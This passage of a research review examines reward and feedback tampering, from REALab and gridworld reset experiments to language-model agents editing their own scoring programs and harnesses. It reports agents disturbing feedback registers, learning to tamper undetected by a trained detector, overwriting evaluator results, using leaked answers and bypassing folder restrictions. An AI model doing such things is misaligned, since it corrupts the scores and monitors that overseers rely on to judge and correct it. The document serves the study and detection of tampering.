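Whether the smaller differences are meaningful depends on how much the rates vary between seeds. With 5,000 episodes, the rate for any one trained agent is accurate to within about a percentage point, but another training run could produce a different agent. Uesato and colleagues report that rates varied by less than 3 points between seeds for all but the standard agents. If the two runs of each agent differed by the full 3 points, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two agents would extend about 9 points either way, because each agent has only two runs. The reductions of 14 and 12 points from decoupling would still be clear, but the 7-point benefit of importance weighting and the 6 points by which decoupled Q-learning exceeds the baseline would not. If the runs differed by only 1 point, the interval would extend about 3 points either way, and all four differences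 would be clear.

If decoupled Q-learning does corrupt its feedback more than the baseline, it may have an incentive to do so. Uesato and colleagues suggest that importance weighting may work less well when a neural network estimates the values, since the proof covers only agents that keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Another possible reason is lack of skill, since this agent's return is about 3 points below the baseline's and slower agents have more time to corrupt their feedback by accident. Uesato and colleagues do not report a matched baseline that would distinguish these two explanations.

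Decoupling had less effect on the task than on the registers. For policy gradients, it raised the return from 13.4 to 13.7, which is within the variation between seeds. For Q-learning the gain was larger, from 9.5 to 11.9.

### Corruption by agents that cannot gain from it

The baseline agent passed the threshold in 6 percent of episodes, although moving the blocks could not raise its reward. The imitation agents passed it in 8 percent, and they could not gain from moving the blocks either, because their demonstrations also bypassed the register. All three agents collected plenty of apples. Their corruption is therefore best explained as a side effect of doing the task in a room with loose blocks.

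The decoupled policy gradient agent's tampering rate of 6 percent matches the baseline, so it gives no sign of a tampering incentive, at least for gaps large enough to pass the threshold. Without the baseline, the same rate would look like a small remaining problem with the algorithm.

However, the baseline agent's tampering rate fell to 2 percent when Uesato and colleagues added a penalty for detected tampering to its reward, and its return fell only from 14.8 to 14.4. The original agent could have avoided most of the accidents with little loss of return, but it had no reason to. Decoupled approval has the same limitation, because it removes the reward for disturbing the register but does not reward the agent for being careful. In a setting where one accident does lasting damage, a rate of 6 percent could be far too high.

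The two imitation rows give little evidence about imitation learning when the agent can tamper with its feedback, because Uesato and colleagues did not publish a corruption rate for the imitation agents that learned through registers.

### Seeking out registers and running into them

The standard agent that Kumar and colleagues observed went straight for the registers, but the ordinary approval agent mostly gathered apples. In one recorded episode, it came across a register and threw it, which produced high observed feedback. It then returned to the task. Uesato and colleagues say that agents of this kind tampered if and only if their route through the task brought them to a register.

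Myopic optimisation explains the difference. Suppose a register is ten steps away, in a corner with no apples. The standard agent can learn to walk there because the reward at the end counts towards the value of every step on the way. An approval agent considers only the score for its next action, and the approver gives a low score to walking away from the apples, so the agent should stay on its route. If that route passes the register, a single action can raise the next score, and the agent has learned to take that action.

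Approval policy gradients could tamper in 18 percent of episodes and still earn 13.4 because a throw takes little time and the avatar then keeps collecting apples.

The rates for ordinary approval agents therefore depend heavily on the floor plan. Moving the registers into an empty corner should lower these agents' rates towards the baseline, though the learning rule would favour tampering as much as before, whereas putting a register in the doorway to the large apple should raise them. Uesato and colleagues conclude that myopic optimisation may be enough by itself when every opportunity to tamper is far from the best route, but they warn against assuming that this holds elsewhere. It would not hold for the personal assistant, which talks all day to the user who rates it. It may also fail for an agent that issues high-level instructions, because a single instruction could cover the whole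 trip to a distant register.

The decoupled Q-learning agent ignored the registers in its recorded episode and kept collecting apples. All of these descriptions come from watching videos, and Uesato and colleagues do not count how often each kind of behaviour occurred. It would help to know, for example, what share of disturbances began with a detour away from the nearest apple.

### Training against a tampering detector

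A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability that an agent was tampering, using labelled examples from standard and baseline agents. They then trained a new standard agent with that probability as a penalty in its reward, and ended the episode whenever the probability went above one half.

Before using the detector this way, they tested it on a standard agent that had played no part in the detector's training. It flagged every episode in which the agent tampered, and 98 percent of the agent's episodes overall. They do not say how often this agent tampered, but if the rate was close to the 78 percent average, the detector wrongly flagged about a fifth of its episodes. Using the detector as a training signal also reduced the baseline agent's corruption rate to 2 percent.

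The detector failed for the new standard agent, which passed the threshold in 84 percent of episodes and earned a true return of 1.2, about the same as a standard agent with no detector. The agent tampered without being caught in 46 percent of episodes, more than half of those in which it tampered.

The good result on the held-out agent did not predict this, because that agent had learned without the detector and had no incentive to avoid it. Training against the detector rewards any behaviour that the detector misses. The detector may also have learned to recognise the standard agent's usual behaviour more than corruption in general, because it ended 0 percent of the baseline agent's episodes early, although a few percent of them passed the threshold.

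The agent learned to evade the detector later in training than standard agents learn to tamper. Uesato and colleagues worry that such a delay could mislead designers who rely on a detector. It might find tampering early on, and the penalty might appear to cure it, without the designers realising that the agent has switched to tampering they cannot see. In this experiment, the designers would have noticed that tampering continued, because the detector still caught it in about 38 percent of episodes (calculated by subtraction).

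One alternative is to keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the trained agent. Another is to penalize detected tampering while training with an algorithm such as decoupled approval, so that the agent also has no incentive to tamper in ways the detector misses.

A third possibility is to stop the agent from learning from suspicious experience. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* does this with a practical version of current-reward-function optimisation. When a new experience brings a reward that the agent did not predict, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In a small gridworld, discarding experiences worked better than replacing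 their rewards with a large penalty, because penalised experiences stayed in the agent's memory and made later comparisons less reliable. The method needs some initial data free of reward hacking, and it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on simulated robots.

### Seek-Avoid

Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simpler task, Seek-Avoid, in which the avatar gathers objects with positive rewards and avoids those with negative ones. The standard agent passed the threshold in 68 percent of episodes and had a true return of 1.6, while the baseline agent passed it in 1 percent and had a true return of 14.1. All the approval agents, decoupled or not, passed it in 1 percent of episodes, except decoupled Q-learning with importance weighting, which passed it in 3 percent.

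Myopic optimisation alone does not explain the approval agents' low tampering rates on Seek-Avoid. For this task, Uesato and colleagues trained the approving network with a penalty for tampering, calculated from the true and observed rewards, so the agents learned from a supervisor that already disapproved of disturbing the registers. They attribute the low rates to this change. They mention that approvers trained without the penalty tampered often on Seek-Avoid, and that agents learning from those approvers did too.

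An approver trained without the penalty often moved the blocks, even though it learned from the true rewards and gained nothing by moving them. Accidental disturbance must therefore be common in this task. The approver is normally the baseline agent's own value network, so the 1 percent baseline may also come from an agent trained with the penalty. If so, part of the gap between 68 and 1 percent reflects the penalty.

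Uesato and colleagues do not give tampering rates for agents trained with the penalty-free approver, or say whether the decoupled agents were among those that tampered often. This information is needed to test decoupling on this task. Even a decoupled agent trained with that approver might disturb many registers, because it would be following careless advice. Running both approvers on both tasks would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the approver.

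### Seeds, layout and replication

The standard agents' rates varied by 20 percentage points across three seeds. Uesato and colleagues think the very large observed returns made training unstable. The main finding still holds, because the gap to the baseline is more than three times as large as this variation. But the differences between 78 percent on Unlock Door and 68 percent on Seek-Avoid, and between 78 percent and the detector-trained agent's 84 percent, may be due to chance.

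The hand-tuned layout is a more serious limitation. Moving the registers until agents could discover them is reasonable if the aim is to compare other agents with a standard agent that tampers. But it means the 78 percent rate doesn't show how often an agent would discover tampering by chance in a room that nobody had adjusted. The ranking of agents within one layout is better evidence than any single rate.

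The simulated approver also made the task easier than it would be with human approvers. It scored every action with the value estimates of an agent that had already mastered the task. A person giving one score per second without a break would need more than three years to give 100 million scores. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms use too much data for people to supply, and point to other work in which agents learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. It is unknown whether decoupled approval still prevents tampering with so little feedback.

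No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues called REALab "our internal platform" when they shared drafts of the two papers. It runs on an internal simulator based on the Unity game engine, and it seems never to have been released publicly or rebuilt elsewhere. Outsiders can watch the videos but cannot move the registers, lower the threshold or run more seeds.

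Later experiments have used other environments. *Modification-Considering Value Learning* cites REALab but adds false rewards to standard simulated robots instead. One robot arm, for example, earns a single bonus of 50 if it holds its tip in a small hidden region for 15 frames. The experimenters know exactly which part of the reward is false, and random exploration rarely triggers it, so there should be less accidental tampering to subtract from the results than with REALab's loose blocks. The paper reports ten seeds with 95 percent confidence intervals. Agents without the paper's protective filter learned to pursue the false rewards, while agents with it performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

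Farquhar and colleagues released the code for a gridworld in which an agent can block the camera that monitors its work. An agent that optimised only its next step did not block the camera, while agents with longer horizons learned to do so. The myopic and standard agents in REALab differed in a similar way.

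## Experiments in which the value of tampering can be calculated

When an agent blocks a camera or changes a register, experimenters can see that it is interfering with its feedback, but they usually cannot tell how much it stands to gain. In two studies from November 2026, Metoyer used tasks small enough to calculate the gain and compared it with the behavior of trained agents. The gain was tiny, but the option to tamper stopped almost every agent from learning the task.

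### A reward for relieving needs

In the main task, DoorKey, the agent moves around a small grid and has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. It has seven actions and sees only a 7-by-7 area at a time. Reaching the goal at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640, so an agent that arrives in 17 steps receives about 0.98. The agent gets no reward before reaching the goal, and an untrained agent rarely reaches it by chance.

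To speed up learning, Metoyer added a satiation reward, modelled on biological needs such as hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had defined the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it reduces an animal's drive, meaning the distance between its internal state and its ideal state. Metoyer's agent has three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick something up, and to open or close a door. Each need starts the episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to 1. The drive D is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The satiation reward for a step is

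D before the step − D after the step

If we ignore the growth of needs, picking up the key lowers the need it relieves from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.25. The first new view lowers its need from 0.5 to 0.4 and gives a reward of 0.09. A step that relieves no need gives a small negative reward, because the needs grow. At a growth rate of 1/160 per step, the first such step gives a reward of about −0.02.

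In the tampering version, the seventh action, which otherwise does nothing, resets all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step gives the agent the full reward of 0.75 at once. This is input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terminology, because the need levels are inputs to the reward function.

### The cap on what pressing can earn

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* had already proposed a cap as a defence. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that limiting the reward per step limits the gain from tampering, while the cost of tampering in lost work on the task stays the same. The satiation reward has a cap on the whole episode built in. Over T steps it adds up to

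(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The intermediate drive values cancel in the sum, so the total reward is D₀ − D_T. The final drive D_T cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed D₀ = 0.75. A reset only sets one of the drive values to zero, so repeated presses cannot raise the total above this cap. If the agent presses, lets its needs grow for 20 steps at 1/160 per step and presses again, the second press yields a reward of 0.047, but the growth has already lowered the total by 0.047. Metoyer proves that the cap also holds with discounting, where the total equals D₀ minus a weighted average of the later drive levels.

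An episode that never reaches the goal earns no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75. Metoyer found the shortest route to the goal on each of 200 layouts and replayed it without using the reset. With a discount factor of 0.99, the route earned at least 1.42 on every layout at a growth rate of 1/160, and at least 1.19 at 1/40. Every optimal policy on these layouts therefore reaches the goal, since this route gives a higher return than any amount of pressing without reaching the goal. Metoyer made this check after the training runs. It assumes that the agent knows the whole layout, but the trained agents saw only part of it.

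### A break-even price for tampering

An optimal agent can press the reset and still solve the task, so the cap does not show how much tampering adds. To measure this gain, Metoyer used value iteration to calculate the best possible policy on a simplified 7-by-5 grid. Value iteration repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values settle. The gain is the value difference defined earlier, with pressing the reset as the form of tampering.

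| Growth per step | Best policy with a free reset | Gain from the reset | Price per press at which pressing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | Presses once, reaches the goal in 12 steps | 0.012 | 0.0114 |
| 1/40 | Presses twice, reaches the goal in 13 steps | 0.048 | 0.035 |

The gains are small because the agent has to pick up the key and open the door to reach the goal, and doing so relieves the same needs. A press mostly makes that relief come a few steps sooner.

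The last column gives a second measure of the incentive, the break-even penalty. This is the smallest fixed penalty per press that would stop an optimal agent from pressing at all. As the penalty rises, the best policy presses less and eventually stops. If the best policy without a penalty presses only once, the break-even penalty is close to the value difference. If it presses twice, the break-even penalty reflects only the more valuable press, while the value difference includes both. At 1/40, one press is worth roughly 0.035 and the other adds roughly 0.013.

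Designers can compare the break-even penalty for tampering directly with the reward for the task. Here it is between 1 and 4 percent of the reward for reaching the goal. But designers can only penalise tampering that they can recognise. Metoyer's agents tamper by taking a single labelled action, whereas the agent that Uesato and colleagues trained against a detector found ways to move the blocks without being detected.

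The simplified grid leaves out the need for new views, so the incentive in the full task is probably larger. The replayed routes give a rough idea of its size. At 1/160, the lowest return on any of the 200 layouts was 1.42 without the reset and 1.48 with one or two presses added. The difference of about 0.06 is still small compared with the reward for reaching the goal.

### What the trained agents did

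Metoyer trained the agents for 2 million steps per run with PPO, the policy gradient algorithm that Uesato and colleagues also used. The runs covered two growth rates, each with and without advantage normalisation. This optional step rescales PPO's estimates of how much better or worse each action was than expected. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes over the last tenth of training.

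| Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

In a second task, KeyCorridor, the agent unlocks a door and picks up a ball. The reset reduced the number of solved runs in this task from 20 of 20 to none. The satiation reward also became worse than no satiation reward. With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs.

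Besides pressing the reset, the failing agents picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes, but they opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent and usually ran out of time. When Metoyer replayed their final policies, the agents collected 93 to 96 percent of the largest possible satiation return. Their total return was less than half of what the best routes to the goal earn, so they would have received more reward by doing the task.

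### Charging for each press

Metoyer next made agents pay for each press, at a growth rate of 1/160 and with normalisation on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) | Episode length (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

A penalty of 0.01 per press is just below the break-even point, so the best policy on the simplified grid still presses once and then walks to the goal. The trained agents pressed about 27 times per episode and so lost about 0.27 in reward, many times more than the best policy gains from the reset. With a penalty of 0.1, every run solved the task, but learning was slower than without the reset, and agents in 7 of the 20 runs still pressed at least once per episode on average.

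The recovery at 0.1 surprised Metoyer, who already knew the break-even price but had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task. The recovery fits the calculation only loosely, because Metoyer tested no price between 0.01 and 0.1. Any break-even price in that range would fit equally well, including the rough figure of 0.06 for the full task.

A penalty of 0.1 per press also has a large effect on untrained agents. An agent acting at random presses about 91 times per episode, so it would lose about 9.1 in reward, several times more than it could earn from the goal and the satiation reward combined. Training would therefore discourage frequent pressing from the start, even if the agent had no chance of finding the best policy.

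### A prediction fixed in advance

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer used automated search to design the satiation reward. Each candidate reward was based on four needs, relieved by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. Over 1,560 training runs, the search varied how much each need counted, how far an event relieved it and how fast it grew back. It selected the rewards that best helped agents learn two tasks, neither of which had a working reset. Metoyer then gave agents a reset to test whether a reward selected for usefulness would also resist tampering.

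Before any of these runs, Metoyer published a rule for predicting the result. If P₀, the payoff from pressing the reset on the first step, was positive, Metoyer predicted worse learning with the reset. P₀ could have been negative because the search could give a need a negative weight, and an immediate press would then have reduced the agent's reward. The selected reward had a P₀ of 0.64, so the rule predicted worse learning.

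The prediction was correct. Metoyer measured learning by the area under the learning curve, which is the average success rate over training. The area fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. Agents trained on the task reward alone had an average area of 0.286, so under the reset, agents again did worse with the extra reward than without it.

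This result is useful because the first study had weaker safeguards. Metoyer's own statement is the only evidence of when its predictions were fixed, and a software fault caused it to miss door openings during the first episode in each copy of the environment. The collapse occurred again in the second study, which had a public timestamp and corrected software.

But Metoyer tested only one reward with the reset, and its P₀ was positive. Without testing a reward whose P₀ is negative, we cannot tell whether the sign of P₀ separates rewards that collapse from rewards that don't. A positive P₀ also does not mean that an agent gets more reward by abandoning the task than by completing it. This satiation reward can give at most 0.64 per episode, while reaching the goal in 20 steps gives 0.97 from the task alone.

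### Why press counts mislead

In the second study, agents with the reset pressed it about 39 times per episode towards the end of training, less than half of what random play would produce in a full-length episode. They pressed it on 7.9 percent of steps, compared with 14.3 percent (one action in seven) for random play. The raw count is high mainly because failed episodes are long, so it does not by itself show determined tampering.

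In the first study, all 80 runs with the reset averaged more than five presses per episode. The median press rates per step were 6.1 and 9.6 percent at the slower growth rate, lower than the rate under random play, and 27.0 and 18.9 percent at the faster one.

An agent can have an incentive to press even if it presses less often than random play. The best policy on the simplified grid presses once in 12 steps (8.3 percent), which is more often than the failing agents press in one of the two settings with the same growth rate. Measuring presses per step removes the effect of episode length, but one useful press on the way to the goal can give the same rate as dozens of presses in an episode that never reaches the goal.

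In three of the four settings, agents used the seventh action far more often when it worked as a reset than when it did nothing. In the fourth, the rates were 9.6 and 8.1 percent, so the reset made little difference. With normalisation on, the share of steps spent pressing rose to 25 percent at the slower growth rate and 71 percent at the faster one after 200,000 steps, so training reinforced pressing at first. The shares later fell to 6.1 and 27.0 percent.

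### A strong incentive or a failure to learn

Metoyer's agents tampered and ended up with less reward than a competent agent gets without tampering. The calculation therefore rules out the simplest incentive-based explanation for the drop from 71 solved runs to 2, that giving up the task for the reset earns more reward. Someone who saw only the drop would probably conclude that the agents had a strong incentive to tamper. In REALab, by contrast, the standard agents clearly earned more reward by tampering. Experimenters can compare the rewards with and without tampering in other environments before they attribute tampering to a strong incentive.

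However, the incentive is much larger for an agent that cannot yet solve the task. At a growth rate of 1/160, the needs of an agent that never relieved them would reach their maximum in 80 steps, and its discounted return for a full episode would be about −1.5. Frequent pressing would raise that to about 0.7, so the reset is worth about 2.2 to this agent, compared with 0.012 to the optimal agent on the simplified grid. A real beginner relieves some needs by accident, so its gain would be smaller, but it could still be large enough to steer early training towards pressing. Uesato and colleagues distinguish the direction of the next update from the policy that training eventually reaches, and the incentive to press can be strong in the first sense and weak in the second.

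Metoyer suggests an untested explanation for why agents then fail to progress. A nearly random agent presses about every seven steps, which keeps its needs low and already earns most of the cap. It can still learn from the satiation reward, but mainly about when to press, and the frequent rewards for pressing may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The reset also removes the satiation reward's intended help. Seven steps after a press, the need to pick something up, which grows by 1/160 per step, has reached only 0.044, so picking up the key earns 0.002 instead of 0.25.

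The training records fit this account. Half the runs had reached the goal by about step 27,000, presumably by chance. Of the 77 runs that reached it but later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before their success rate declined. The agents in the other 70 never learned it, so they did not abandon a working solution for the reset. Their final policies also spread their choices almost as widely as a random policy would.

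PPO also got stuck without the reset. In the 9 runs that failed at a growth rate of 1/40, the agents kept picking up and dropping the key. At an even faster rate, agents that did this had an average discounted return of −0.94, although Metoyer found a route to the goal worth at least 0.97 on every layout.

Osei (2026) reports a similar failure in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and it is rewarded for each square that its sensor does not read as dirty. A scripted policy that hid dirt scored 24.0 and one that cleaned scored 23.9, but the trained agent never delivered dirt to the bin. Hiding takes one action once the robot reaches the dirt, so random exploration finds it far more easily than carrying dirt to the bin. Hiding is also quicker, so discounting gives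 it some advantage.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* reports a larger shortfall in a gridworld boat race. The trained language models stepped back and forth over one tile for an observed reward of about 22, when completing laps would have earned about 50. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the models did not alter their reward, but they too settled on a policy that scored poorly on the reward they were trained on. A small bonus for varied choices did not help, and a larger one made their output incoherent.

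The choice of algorithm may matter a lot. In *PPO vs. SAC*, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026) trained both algorithms on the same simulated two-armed robot. PPO tended to linger where it could collect partial rewards and succeeded 7.4 percent of the time. SAC, which stores past experience and can learn from the same rare success many times, succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Metoyer used only PPO, with almost the same settings throughout, so an algorithm that replays its early visits to the goal might learn DoorKey despite the reset.

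It is less clear that more exploration would help, because the choices of Metoyer's agents never narrowed enough. By contrast, *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) describes PPO getting stuck in front of a wall because its choices narrow before it finds a way around.

Longer training might also change the result. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents were rewarded for encountering things they could not predict. A television whose channel they could change drastically slowed their learning, but some eventually reached the goal consistently when trained for long enough. Metoyer's runs stopped at 2 million steps, with a learning rate that shrank throughout, so they cannot show whether the agents were stuck or only slow.

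A more direct test would be to train an agent without the reset until it solves DoorKey, then switch the reset on and continue training. If the agent adds a press or two and keeps reaching the goal, the original agents probably failed because they never learned to solve the task. If it stops reaching the goal, the small incentive calculated for an optimal agent poorly predicts what PPO will do, even when the agent already knows the better policy.

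## Comparing reported and trusted scores in language-model agents

Metoyer could calculate the value of tampering because DoorKey fits on a small grid, but nobody can do this for a language model that spends an hour writing and running code. Experimenters can still measure the gap between reported and trusted scores, much as the register measure does. A coding agent usually works in a folder called a workspace, which may contain the program that scores its work. An experimenter who keeps a protected copy of that program can score the same work twice, once with the copy the agent could edit and once with the protected one.

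Suppose an agent has to train an image classifier, and its classifier labels 82 percent of the test images correctly. The agent edits the scoring program to report 97 percent, while a protected copy of the program still reports 82 percent. The trusted score of 82 corresponds to true feedback, the reported score of 97 to observed feedback, and the 15-point difference to the write-read discrepancy.

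The correspondence with REALab is limited because two scoring programs calculate their values separately, and the results can differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. In REALab, by contrast, the register stores a value that the feedback provider wrote to it, so any difference between the written and stored values must have arisen in the register. The trusted score may also be wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives agents 154 hard programming problems and opportunities to cheat on them, notes that the original scoring program sometimes accepts only one output when several would be correct.

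A more important limit is that the agent often does not learn from the score, which was also true in METR's evaluations. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an exception. During training, a model has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and it receives an observed reward of 1 if a test program that it can edit returns a pass. The experimenters calculate the true reward separately and never show it to the model. They count a run as cheating if the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The model is trained on the observed reward, so training can reinforce tampering. Without such training, an agent that alters its score is acting on habits from earlier training or on its interpretation of the instructions.

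### A scoring program inside the workspace

RewardHackingAgents, a benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen, tests language models on machine-learning engineering. Its three tasks are predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images, and judging the sentiment of sentences. In each episode, the agent proposes edits to the files in a fresh workspace. The benchmark applies the edits, runs the training and scoring programs, and compares the reported score with a trusted one.

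The benchmark covers two ways to cheat. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the code that calculates or reports the score. In leakage, the training program reads the test data. Leakage may not produce a gap between the reported and trusted scores, because a model that has already seen the test answers also does well under the protected scoring program. Atinafu and Cohen therefore log the files that the training program opens.

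Every agent ran under four access regimes. A scripted attacker tried both ways to cheat in 120 episodes per regime with each of two language models. Natural agents, which were told only to improve the score, ran for 240 episodes per regime with each model.

| Access regime | Agent's edits can change the score | Training can read test data | Scripted attacks that worked | Natural-agent episodes compromised |
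|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Yes | Tampering and leakage | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | No | Yes | Leakage | 0% |
| Test data denied | Yes | No | Tampering | 50% |
| Both protections | No | No | None | 0% |

The scripted attacker serves as a positive control. It succeeded in every episode where a route was open, so the zeros elsewhere don't come from routes that didn't work or detectors that missed tampering. Locking the evaluator brought the natural agents' rate to zero because the benchmark ignored their edits when it calculated the score, so the agents may be as ready to edit the evaluator as before.

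The natural agents tried to alter the evaluator in about half of episodes, and the logs contain no attempts at leakage. Any edit to the evaluation program counts as an attempt, even one that only changes how it prints the result. Many of the edits must have done more than that, since reported scores were often well above trusted ones when the evaluator was open. The rate combines two designs of natural agent, which could have very different rates individually. Both language models are also small and old by current standards, at about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the rate is a poor guide to what newer models do.

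### Mismatches that nobody caused

Atinafu and Cohen also ran a no-op agent, which makes no edits. In the open regime, its reported and trusted scores still differed in 7 of 120 episodes with the smaller model and 4 of 120 with the larger one. They label these episodes inconclusive and suggest that noise in the benchmark or small differences between copies of the data may have caused the mismatches. This explanation is probably incomplete, because no mismatch occurred in the 240 no-op episodes where the benchmark denied access to test data, even though the workspace copy of the evaluator reported the score there too. If mismatches were equally likely in both regimes, all 11 would fall in the same regime only about once in a thousand times.

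If a mismatch alone counted as tampering, the no-op agent would have a tampering rate of 3 to 6 percent. Atinafu and Cohen therefore require separate evidence that the agent edited the evaluator or that training read the test data. They detect edits by comparing the evaluator's digital fingerprint before and after the episode.

Mismatches also occur without tampering in larger systems. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran 1,929 archived evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The archived pass-or-fail verdict differed from the majority of three reruns in 23 cases, or 1.2 percent. In seven of these, someone had since revised the list of required tests. In nine, the tests needed a web page that the isolated rerun could not reach. The last seven have no known cause and disappeared on a second computer.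 The best version of the agent had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so the mismatches did not change which came first, though they might have if the scores had been closer.

Because the method requires an edit to the evaluation program, an episode in which the agent corrupted its score another way, for instance by changing a software library that the program uses, could be classed as inconclusive. The no-op agent is also a limited baseline. It measures how often the scores disagree by themselves, but it never works on the task, so it cannot show how often an agent with nothing to gain would edit the evaluator while fixing something else. REALab's baseline agent collected apples among the same loose blocks as the other agents, so it could show how often an agent with nothing to gain would disturb the blocks while doing its task.

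### Attempts that never reach the score

An edit can also leave the score unchanged. The image classifier example gives four cases, with invented numbers.

| What happens | Evidence of an attempt | Reported minus trusted score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the scoring program | Yes | 15 |
| The agent edits a file that the scoring program never reads | Yes | 0 |
| The agent submits answers that it found online | Only if the log covers web access | 0 |
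| The agent changes nothing, but the two programs round differently | No | 1 |

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) collected real examples of the middle two cases. From more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, they selected 456 with complete records, and three annotators reviewed each one. They found 419 separate episodes of reward hacking across 314 runs. This 69 percent share of runs does not estimate how often agents cheat, because the selection includes runs in which someone had elicited the cheating. Their definition of reward hacking is also broader than tampering and includes reading hidden answers or exploiting weak scoring rules.

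The annotators could not assign 43 percent of the episodes to a known weakness in the task. In roughly half of those, the agent relied on something in its workspace that the scoring program never used. By that count, about a fifth of all episodes were attempts that could not have worked. On a planning task, one agent bypassed its restrictions and placed an answer in a protected output folder. The scoring program rejected the file and the reward stayed at 0, so comparing reported and trusted scores would not have revealed the attempt.

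In another task, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public copy of the task, converted them to the required format and received the full reward. A protected scoring program would have given the same reward, because the answers were right. Another agent earned the same score by solving the task, so only a record of how each agent produced its answers can distinguish the two.

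Researchers disagree about how to label a failed tampering attempt. Zheng and colleagues count it as a violation whether or not the reward changed. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in long conversations, also flags blocked attempts, but treats the score as untrustworthy only if the behaviour changed the final verdict. People choosing between models by their scores need to know how often cheating affected a score. Attempts are more informative for studying tampering, because their effect on the score depends partly on how well designers protected the benchmark. A rate that combines attempts and affected scores would fall when designers improve their protections, even if the agents behaved as before.

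Detecting tampering attempts takes more than reading what the agent wrote. Zheng and colleagues' system also records which files entered the scoring program and where the reward came from. It gave a verdict on 126 of 144 test runs and was right in 121 of them, or 96 percent. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as errors, the figure falls to 84 percent. On a different sample, a language model that saw only the task, the agent's actions and the final outcome was right in 36 percent of runs, worse than a coin toss. It missed 65 percent of the cheating runs and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the runs without cheating.

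### Edits that later versions inherit

In REALab, a push to the base block distorts every later reading. Language-model agents can do similarly lasting damage if they can rewrite their own harness, the program that runs the model, gives it tools, and measures and records its results. Self-improving agents repeatedly change the harness, test the new version and keep versions that score well. In one example from *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, two lines in a mostly harmless change overwrote the recorded accuracy with a perfect score.

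The audit used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to examine the public records of five systems. Four evolve agents or their harnesses. The fifth, ScientistOne, does automated research and changes shared files in its workspace.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

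Findings accumulated in the two systems with long runs. The final best agent had an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some findings from the first ten iterations were still present after 80 to 100.

These percentages depend on an auditor that makes mistakes. To measure its accuracy, the researchers inserted pairs of edits into real harness changes, one tampered and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9 percent of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. Because one iteration can contain many edits, false alarms can add up. If a clean change had ten edits and Luna wrongly flagged each independently with a probability of 6.3 percent, it would report at least one finding 48 percent of the time. Ordinary edits are probably easier to clear than ones written to resemble tampering,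 so the true rate of false alarms should be lower. AFlow's 18.3 percent also suggests that Luna does not flag everything. Still, the table counts suspected tampering, and it would help to know how many findings Luna reports in harness changes by programmers who gain nothing from the score.

The audit's definition is also wider than reward tampering. It covers missing components, unauthorised access and results credited to the wrong source, regardless of whether an edit raised the score. In AFlow, 48 percent of findings concern where a result came from. Ding and colleagues reran 15 versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, including its best, and the reruns matched 98.8 percent of the archived verdicts. This suggests that many findings in that system had little effect on its main results.

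The persistence of tampered edits is closer to evidence of an incentive than the other findings are. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the score determines which harness survives, so selection favours edits that inflate the score, much as a learning algorithm would. However, an edit that doesn't raise the score can also survive because it entered in the same version as a useful one. If tampered edits lasted longer than harmless edits of the same age, that would be evidence that selection favours them.

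### Planting the opportunity

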